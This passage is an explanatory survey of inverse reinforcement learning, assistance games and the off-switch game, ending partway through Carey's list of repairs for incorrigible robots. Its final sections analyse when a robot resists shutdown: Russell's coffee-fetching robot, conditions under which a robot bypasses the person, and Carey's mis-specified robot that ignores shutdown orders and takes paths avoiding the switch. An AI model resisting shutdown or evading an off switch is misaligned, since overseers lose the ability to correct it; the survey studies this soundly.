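Noisy choices reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational ones, provided the observer knows exactly how the noise works. A perfectly rational translator shows only that resting is better than working when she is tired, while one who rests on 90% of tired days also shows how much better. The ambiguity is often harmless, because an observer who only wants a best policy for the same environment can use any reward that differs from the true one only by shaping.

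### Watching someone in two settings

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found what it takes to recover the reward itself. They assumed a person who chooses according to Rust's logit formula. The logarithm of each choice probability is then Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The observer knows every term on the right-hand side except V, and any choice of V gives exactly one reward function that fits the behaviour. The translator has four rewards, but her behaviour gives only two independent probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers remain free. The same freedom explains why the more flexible version of Rust's model could not distinguish a short-sighted Zurcher from a far-sighted one.

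An observer who also sees behaviour under the same reward but different transition probabilities, or a different discount factor, gets a second equation with its own unknown V. Since R is the same in both, the observer can set the right-hand sides equal and solve for the two value functions. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the reward up to an added constant, provided the settings differ enough that only constants can cancel out between the equations.

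For the translator, any two different discount factors are enough. At γ = 0.4, for example, the woman who rests in order to earn more would work through her tired days, while the woman who enjoys her days off would still take them. It may be hard to observe one person under two discount factors, but a higher chance that the work will soon end has the same effect as a lower discount factor, as in Shapley's games. The two settings should not be nearly identical, because small errors in the estimated probabilities would then cause large errors in the reward.

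*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer can't infer an agent's preferences about variables the agent can't affect, however many settings the observer sees. If the translator likes sunny days, her enjoyment adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it never influences her choices.

An assumption can also replace a second setting. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is enough to know one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. If the observer knows that a day off gives the translator no immediate reward, whether rested or tired, that determines both free numbers.

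### When the observer doesn't know how the person plans

All these results assume that the observer knows how a person's reward turns into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper uses the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer then has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy alone.

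The translator's policy has at least these explanations:

- She is rational and wants the money.
- She is anti-rational and wants to avoid money. Her planner always picks the worst policy for her reward, and her reward is the original one with the sign reversed.
- She is indifferent. Her planner produces this policy whatever her reward is, so her reward could be anything.

Watching a person in more settings doesn't help, because each explanation of her behaviour can be extended to whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if her reward is completely unknown, then whatever a machine does for her, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

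When many explanations fit the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Adding a step that runs the planner on the reward turns any such program into a program for the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into an explanation. The planner can ignore the reward and follow the policy, or the reward can be 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else, with a planner that looks one step ahead. These empty explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

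Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer because it includes facts about the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to state how large such effects are and when they occur. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The problem of the reversed sign doesn't depend on the conjecture, because turning a rational money-lover into an anti-rational money-hater takes only two minus signs, so neither explanation is much simpler than the other.

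In their poker example, the same action fits two exactly opposite reward functions, even if the player is rational. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat her, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the cards, which suggest she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests he has the better hand. An observer could tell which by seeing whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but only if they knew which parts of her brain, or lines of her code, represented each.

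### Learning the planner from data

People do judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Quite weak assumptions may be enough, such as that people usually do better at getting what they want than at avoiding it. Under that assumption, the translator doesn't hate money. Her behaviour can't confirm the assumption, but it is hard to imagine helping anyone without it.

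Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine knows the person's true reward in some of the tasks.

The "people" were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, another saw only nearby rewards, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. The remaining two discounted the future *hyperbolically*, like someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but on day 30 takes the $100 instead of waiting another day. Each of the six agents also had a noisy version. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential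 Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier identifiability results assume nobody discounts hyperbolically.

The researchers used a neural network in place of the planner, and either trained it to imitate a standard model of the person or let it learn from the agent's own behaviour. They then inferred the rewards, planned optimally for them, and measured what share of the maximum true reward the plan obtained. The table averages their published percentages.

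| Planner | Six noise-free agents | Six noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, agent assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, agent assumed noisily rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network learned, starting from an optimal planner | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation, agent assumed close to optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

In these experiments, which involved no real people, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. When the network had no known rewards and didn't start from an optimal planner, the result fell to about 3%, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. But the network planned poorly, and for every noise-free agent, exact calculation with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better than a learned network. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning the biases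 was smaller than the loss from approximate planning, and that better networks could change this. The table supports their conclusion only for the noise-free agents, since exact calculation did badly with most of the noisy ones.

A bias that the observer understands can even help reveal a person's rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one is larger. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people whose behaviour changes as they learn a task, whereas most earlier methods assumed a fixed policy.

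### How much a wrong model matters

Any practical model of a person will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. For the noisily rational model, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the real person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This covers many kinds of noise, but not a procrastinator who usually puts things off. To get the ranking of all policies right, the person must fit the model exactly except for the value of β, which only rescales the reward. If the observer instead models the person as perfectly optimal, no errors are harmless.

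None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2022 that it would. The proof uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in worlds where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

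Shaping causes this. Suppose the translator's discount factor is 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. Her best policy is the same at both, so the observer might infer her true reward, but that reward shaped with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 3,000 for being rested would fit equally well. At her real discount factor, the shaping doesn't fully cancel and leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 3,000 = 30 for every morning she wakes up rested. The best plan under the shaped reward is then never to work.

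Small errors in the observed policy can do even more damage, making the inferred reward nearly the opposite of the true one when someone is almost indifferent. If the translator rests on 50.1% of tired days but the observer records 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite preference. The distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this as a serious error even if she would hardly care.

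These are worst cases, as Skalse and Abate say, and one bad pair of rewards can break a guarantee. An observer who knew that a day's rest couldn't be worth thousands would never infer the shaped reward above. Limiting the possible rewards can restore a guarantee, but only if the true reward is within the limits. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result of this kind, assuming that rewards are bounded and that a noisily rational person acts on a reward close to the true one. The inferred reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own mistaken reward would. The result doesn't cover people who never choose at random.

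### Several players

In a game, the observer also has to work out how the players respond to each other. Suppose two people play matching pennies, but the first now wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. In equilibrium, the first player still shows heads half the time, while the second shows heads one third of the time instead of half. The second player's payoffs haven't changed, and she avoids heads only because it has become too profitable for her opponent. An observer who studied her alone would conclude that she likes tails.

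When a game has several equilibria, the observer must also guess which one the players are in. Two offices that always use the old software may prefer it, or they may be stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for both. In the second case, an observer who assumed that players always reach the best equilibrium would wrongly conclude that the old software suits them better.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a single observed equilibrium reveals little about the players' rewards. It addresses this by assuming entropy-regularised players, who randomise as Rust's formula describes. Each office would then occasionally try the new system, and the observer could infer that office's payoffs from how often it did so, treating the other office as part of the environment.

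Even then, the observer learns only how well each system does on average against what the other office actually does. If the other office uses the new system one day in a thousand, the payoff when both use it has almost no effect on the data, yet anyone advising the offices to switch together would need to know that payoff.

Most methods for several players handle the ambiguity with added assumptions or a rule for choosing among the solutions. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) instead uses samples of equilibrium play to estimate the whole set of payoff tables that fit. For two offices that always use the old system, that set includes tables in which switching together would benefit both and tables in which it would harm both.

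## A person and a robot with one payoff function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the observer watches from outside and that the person ignores it. Harold Zurcher wasn't trying to show Rust what engines cost him when he replaced them, and the Pittsburgh drivers weren't trying to teach a computer their tastes when they chose routes. A household robot is in a different position, because the person knows that it is watching and that it will act on what it learns.

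*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with a robot that infers a person's reward by IRL and then maximises it. First, the robot would adopt the reward as its own. If it inferred from someone's morning trips to the kitchen that they wanted coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward, so that it brings the person coffee.

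The second, harder problem is that IRL assumes the person is pursuing the reward efficiently, but making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what a button does, or make a bad first cup under guidance. IRL cannot represent these interactions because it models the person as acting as though nobody were there.

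### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treated the person and the robot as two players in a game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. Its parts all come from older models:

| Part | Meaning | Inherited from |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | Stochastic game |
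| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The person's actions and the robot's actions | Stochastic game |
| P(s'\|s,aᴴ,aᴿ) | The transition probabilities | Stochastic game |
| γ | The discount factor | Stochastic game |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | IRL |
| R(s,aᴴ,aᴿ;θ) | The reward, which both players receive | IRL for the unknown θ, Dec-POMDP for the shared payoff |
| P₀(s,θ) | The distribution from which chance draws the first state and θ | Dec-POMDP |

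Chance draws θ once, at the start, and only the person sees it. Dec-POMDPs also include this kind of private knowledge. Both players know P₀, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. At every step the players see the state, act, and see each other's actions. The robot's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, because otherwise the robot could work out θ from its payoffs.

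The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. The person still has a reason to teach, and the robot to learn, because a better-informed robot will earn both players more. Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, but the employee has separate interests. In an assistance game, the robot has the same payoff function as the person, so it can fail the person only through ignorance or incompetence.

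### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper's main example has two moves. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

The robot learns nothing more after the person's move, and its payoffs are linear in θ, so it only needs its average estimate of θ, called m here. Making 90 paperclips is worth 90m, making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − m), and making 50 of each is worth 50. The robot should make paperclips if m is above 5/9, staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

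If the person ignores the robot, two paperclips are worth 2θ to them, two staples 2(1 − θ), and one of each 1. The best choice is therefore two of whichever item is worth more, and one of each is a best choice only if θ is exactly 0.5. Choosing this way is an *expert demonstration*, the behaviour that IRL assumes. If a robot that expects this behaviour sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 staples if it sees two staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

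Now suppose the person takes these responses into account. The totals for the two moves are

- two paperclips, then 90 more: 92θ
- two staples, then 90 more: 92(1 − θ)
- one of each, then 50 of each: 1 + 50 = 51.

Making one of each is best when θ is from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554, because 51 is then at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). At θ = 0.49, an expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples would bring the total to 46.92. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less at first but leads to a total of 51.

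The robot has no reason to change its responses when the person behaves this way, because its average estimate is still 0.5 after one of each and about 0.78 after two paperclips. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium, and they are also the best pair available. The expert policy isn't the person's best response to a robot that expects an expert, so expert demonstration is not optimal teaching.

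Here, teaching raises the average payoff over all values of θ only slightly, from 69 with expert demonstration to 69.27, because θ falls in the middle range just 11% of the time. A robot that knew θ from the start would average 69.28, so this change in the person's behaviour recovers nearly all of the payoff lost because the robot doesn't know θ.

### Teaching on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger simulated problem. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of three or ten features, each peaking at a known point on the grid. The robot estimates the weights, θ, with maximum-entropy IRL.

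An expert demonstrator goes straight to the best square and stays there, which shows the robot where that square is and little else. To find a more instructive path, the researchers scored each path by

reward − η × (distance between feature totals)²,

where the distance is between the path's feature totals and those the robot would expect to see from someone with the true θ. The constant η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative. In one illustration the instructive path visited both of the areas with high rewards, and the robot inferred a much better map.

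They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn reward functions. They measured how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ, how far its estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how much the estimate changed the paths it would predict. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three. The F statistic for the difference was above 962 each time, and about 4 would have been statistically significant. The advantage was therefore very consistent, though the F statistic doesn't show how large it was. The teachers were programs that knew which algorithm the robot was running, so the experiment shows what good teaching could achieve but doesn't test whether people teach this way.

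Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderately reliable person. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many values of θ, so the teacher cannot show it which value is right.

### One planner for two players

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, and solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete in general. Assistance games are easier because only the person has private information, θ, and it never changes. The coordinator method of Nayyar and colleagues therefore turns the game into a POMDP with an imaginary planner that has exactly the same information as the robot. The planner chooses an action for the robot and a prescription for the person, which specifies an action for each possible θ. The POMDP has only |S|·|Θ| hidden states because the planner never has to track a growing private history.

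The planner's belief about θ is also the robot's belief. A POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the belief, so there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy depends only on the visible state and its belief about θ, and the person's policy depends only on those and θ itself.

Updating this belief requires knowing how the person chooses:

b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π(aᴴ|s,b,θ),

where π is the person's policy and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on the person's whole policy a distinctive feature of assistance games. One paperclip and one staple mean that θ is exactly 0.5 if they come from an expert, but only that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554 if they come from a teacher.

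The planner still has a great many prescriptions to consider. If θ could take 11 values in the paperclip game, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 prescriptions for the person's single move. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing them. Value iteration for a POMDP works backwards, so by the time it reaches the person's move it already has candidate plans for how the robot will respond. Given such a plan, a person who knows θ faces no uncertainty about the reward or the robot, and can simply pick the best action. The value of a robot plan σ is then

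V_σ(s,θ) = R(s,θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ P(s'|s,aᴴ,aᴿ) V_σ'(s',θ),

where aᴿ is the plan's first action and σ' is the part of the plan that follows aᴴ. In the paperclip game the robot has 27 plans, one response for each of the person's three moves. For each plan and each θ, the computer compares three totals. At θ = 0.5 under the plan described above, these are 46, 46 and 51, so it chooses one of each. The maximum never discards the person's best action, so the result is still optimal.

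Malik and colleagues tested this on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, ordinary value iteration took 395 seconds and the new version took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the ordinary version used up 16 gigabytes of memory and failed, while the new version solved the game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Combined with approximate methods, the new version handled a game with about 10¹⁰ states. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains a neural network to predict θ.

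The new update also does not require the person to be perfectly rational. For a noisily rational person, it replaces the maximum with an average weighted by the probability of each action.

Some solutions involve signalling that nobody programmed. In one version, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and a soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup immediately prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but adding bread would leave the robot unsure, since both recipes need it. The robot can interpret the pause because it knows that someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. With three ingredients, the optimal pairs always made the right dish. When the person acted as if alone and the robot used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), they failed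 up to half the time.

### Agreeing on what an action means

These solutions compute both players' policies together, which nobody can do with a real person. The 2016 paper acknowledges this and leaves open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

Suppose the players in the paperclip game use a reversed code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips". If θ is 0.9, the person makes two staples, worth 0.2, and the robot makes 90 paperclips, for a total of 81.2. The ordinary code gives 82.8, so the reversed one is only slightly worse, and neither player can gain by abandoning it alone. But if the person uses the reversed code and the robot uses the ordinary one, the robot makes 90 staples and the total is 9.2. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern in a related game, where purely communicative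 strategies could teach the robot as fast as possible but could do arbitrarily badly if the players' codes didn't match.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell contrasted such codes with ordinary demonstration. Demonstration conveys less, but it relies only on people doing roughly what they want, and it tends to limit the damage when they make mistakes. A designer therefore has to choose between a robot that learns a lot from people who follow the expected code and one that learns less but can learn from almost anybody.

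In simulations by Malik and colleagues, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught the robot, even if the person was only noisily rational. When the person acted as if alone, the figure fell to about 70% for a rational person and 40% for a noisy one. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach robots, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

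The players might also learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient algorithms for this. It compares what the players earn over many rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

### Treating the person as part of the environment

Two years before CIRL, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described an assistant that observes everything except the person's goal in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Their *hidden-goal MDP* includes the person's policy as a fixed part of the model, so the assistant is the only decision-maker and the problem is a POMDP from the start. The modeller can make the person's policy as irrational as they like, and the person and assistant don't need to agree on how actions signal the goal. But the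 person never adapts to the assistant and so has no reason to teach it.

Even this model is hard to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete even if the world has no randomness, because the person's choices can still be random. They got better results for a restricted version in which the assistant can only offer to do the person's next step. An accepted offer earns a bonus of 1, and a declined one carries no penalty. Suppose the person's actions follow predictably from the goal and the assistant always offers the most likely next step. If the person does something else, that action had a probability of at most one half, so each wrong offer rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, the assistant therefore misses at most three bonuses on average.

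Fern and colleagues also tested their assistants with people in two game-like environments and on finding a folder on a computer. Users needed substantially less effort in all three.

### Learning first and acting afterwards

Another design splits the assistant into two components. One questions or observes the person until it has an estimate of the reward, and the other then maximises that estimate. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and others showed that this design is equivalent to a two-phase assistance game in which all the communication comes first. They argued that a robot can do three things better when communication isn't restricted to the first phase.

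A robot playing an assistance game can make plans that depend on answers it doesn't have yet. Suppose it has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at work and can't be reached, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. If it had to settle the question before acting, it would have to guess or wait until she came home. Instead, it can make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, and ask about the filling when she arrives.

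A robot that both learns Alice's reward function and plans its own actions can also limit itself to questions that affect what it will do. Alice's favourite colour for the house is part of her reward function, so a component that only estimates that function might well ask about it. A robot that also plans can work out that it will never paint the house, and so doesn't need to ask. Finally, it can learn and help within the same task. If it sees Alice getting out flour and fruit while it loads the dishwasher, it can fetch the mixing bowl.

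The paperclip game has the two-phase form, so it shows none of these benefits, and its gain comes entirely from the person's teaching. But all three benefits concern what an optimal robot would do, and a combined problem is harder to solve than two separate ones. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. He thought that building one into the AI systems of the time would not have reduced the largest risks much, because those systems couldn't track uncertainty about goals well enough.

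### People who don't know θ

The definition assumes that the person knows θ from the start and that it never changes. Hadfield-Menell sees a trade-off in how to interpret θ. If θ stands for what would be good for the person overall, it may well be constant, but the person doesn't fully know it and their behaviour reflects it only indirectly. If θ stands for what the person wants today, their behaviour is a better guide to it, but θ changes.

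*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) replaces the person who knows θ with one who is still learning it, such as someone trying tea and coffee for the first time. The robot can usually help if it models this learning. If it treats the person's early choices as noisily rational, the result can be worse than having no robot.

People's preferences change, and better modelling doesn't remove the difficulty this raises. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person as they are now or as they will be in 13 years, and warns that it might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The basic model excludes this possibility by assuming that θ is fixed, so it can't be used to explain what would be wrong with such moulding.

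The robot's prior must also give the true θ a probability above zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system that has data on how much people use a website but none on how much they regret using it.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

A more basic objection is that θ may not exist. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that assuming a utility function makes a false claim about values. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, some pairs of outcomes cannot be ranked, which violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom.

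This would affect how a robot interprets behaviour. Suppose someone is torn between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and picks each about half the time. Under the noisily rational model, the two jobs must be almost equally good, so a modest pay rise in Paris should lead the person to choose Paris. But if the jobs are incommensurable, the person may be just as torn after the pay rise. A robot that treats the hesitation as near-indifference would be confident about a preference the person doesn't have.

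The usual reply is to give the robot several objectives and let it leave some options unranked. It would reject an option only if it is worse than another option on one objective and no better on any other. Spizzirri answers that the robot must still act, and has three ways to choose among the options that remain. It can weight the objectives, which brings back the common scale. It can choose arbitrarily, which he says gives up the claim to be following human values. Or it can ask the person every time, which is impractical.

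The second option is more defensible than he allows. People who face such choices also have to pick something, and picking Rome doesn't commit them to the view that Rome is better. Arbitrary choices still need some care, because a robot could swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome, then swap Rome for the original Paris job, and leave the person worse off than at the start even though each swap was permissible. The robot could avoid this by remembering what it had given up, but then no single utility function would describe its policy. The objection is therefore sound against the standard assistance game, but it doesn't rule out every game with an uncertain robot.

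*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids θ. Its assistant tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which is how much their actions influence what happens. The assistant outperformed earlier methods on synthetic tests and worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. This approach suits a person with several values that can't be measured on a common scale, because it leaves the hard choices to them. But influence is only a stand-in for what people want, and the assistant would give the wrong help to someone who would rather have dinner ready than have more ways to cook it.

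### Several people

When a robot serves several people who disagree, the game no longer has a common payoff. The simplest proposal is for the robot to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Suppose Mia and Tom share the stationery robot, and a paperclip is worth 0.8 to Mia and 0.4 to Tom. Making 90 paperclips gives Mia 72 and Tom 36, for a total of 108. Making 50 of each item gives 100, and making 90 staples gives 72, so the robot should make paperclips.

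Tom can do better by exaggerating. If he convinces the robot that paperclips are worthless to him, it calculates a total of 108 for staples and makes those instead. He then gets 54 instead of 36, while Mia gets 18 instead of 72. A single person had no reason to mislead the robot because they shared the same payoff, but with two people the robot has to consider that their behavior may be strategic.

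In 2020 Arnaud Fickinger, Simon Zhuang, Andrew Critch and others studied this *multi-principal assistance game*. They found that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough share of their payoff through their own work before the robot acts. To misrepresent their preferences, they would have to do work they value less, and they would lose more payoff than the robot's extra help would add. The condition becomes harder to meet as robots become more productive, because people then earn a smaller share of their payoff through their own work.

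Even if Tom and Mia are honest, someone has to decide how much Tom's interests count relative to Mia's before adding up their payoffs, because different people's utilities have no common unit. Watching the two of them can't settle this. Tom's numbers could just as well be twice as large. The totals would then be 144 for paperclips, 150 for 50 of each and 126 for staples, and the robot should make 50 of each.

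## Whether a robot uncertain of its goal accepts being switched off

Even a robot that serves only one person can be wrong about what that person wants, and the person may need to switch it off. A machine with a fixed reward function has a reason to prevent this. In Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist the off switch even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

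In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot that is unsure of the person's reward would behave differently. They modelled this as an assistance game in which the robot makes one decision and the person makes at most one.

### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices:

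- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. For every possible U, this is at least as much as acting yields and at least as much as switching off yields. The same must be true of the averages:

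E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because acting risks a harm the person would have prevented, and switching off risks losing a benefit the person would have allowed.

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for the person to decide yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

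The person's decision has value for the same reason as a signal in the tiger problem, because it could change what happens next. If an agent in an ordinary MDP never learns more about its reward, it can act on the average reward and do just as well. This is not true with the off switch, because the person's decision to press it is evidence about U. If lightning operated the switch instead, its effect would be unrelated to U, and waiting could never be better than the better of the other two choices.

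### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

To put numbers on this, suppose the robot gives +10 a probability of 0.9 and −20 a probability of 0.1. Acting then yields 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting for a perfectly rational person yields 9. But if the person makes the wrong decision one time in five, waiting yields

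0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8,

and the robot does better to act at once.

The point at which the incentive disappears is easy to find when the person errs at a fixed rate e. Let G be the probability of a benefit times its size, and L the probability of a harm times its size. Acting yields G − L, and waiting yields (1 − e)G − eL. Waiting beats both alternatives only if

e < min(G, L) / (G + L).

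In the example just given, G is 9 and L is 2, so the person must be wrong less than 2/11 (about 18%) of the time. In the earlier example, G is 6 and L is 8, and the limit is about 43%. The less sure the robot is that its action is good, the more mistakes it will tolerate from the person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

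Δ = σ² E[π'(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's own best guess. The slope π' measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action if it is slightly better. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because the person's decisions depend on U. The robot should wait whenever Δ is positive.

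For example, suppose the robot expects U to be 10, with a standard deviation of 10. If the person judges U exactly, Δ is 0.83 and the robot waits. If the person's judgement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, Δ is −0.20 and the robot acts. With the same person, a robot whose standard deviation was 20 would wait, since Δ would be 3.2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumption of a normal distribution and found that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

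In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less helpful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind the result: the game lasts one round, the person is rational, and asking the person carries no penalty. Even a small penalty can change the robot's choice. When the robot is 90% sure of a benefit and the person is perfectly rational, waiting adds only 2 to the expected payoff, so the robot would not wait if interrupting the person lowered the payoff by more than that.

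### A robot with the wrong reward function

Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that uncertainty about its goal, θ, makes a robot corrigible only if its programmers have made no serious mistakes.

In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong and the robot values the risky option at 2 + 52θ instead. A faulty robot therefore values the risky option at 2 or 54, both more than the safe option's 1, and takes it whatever the person says. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the payoff is −50. This makes the average payoff negative even if the person always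 gives the best possible instructions.

Adding an off switch partway along the risky path doesn't help. The faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. It still has the correct prior over θ and treats the person's orders as evidence, but no evidence about θ can make it rate the risky option as bad.

Carey then considered several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe option first and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. The average payoff rises to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach the same outcome by a path that avoids the switch, it will take that path.
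- If the programmers add a large reward for shutting down, a correctly programmed robot shuts itself down too, and the average payoff is 0.
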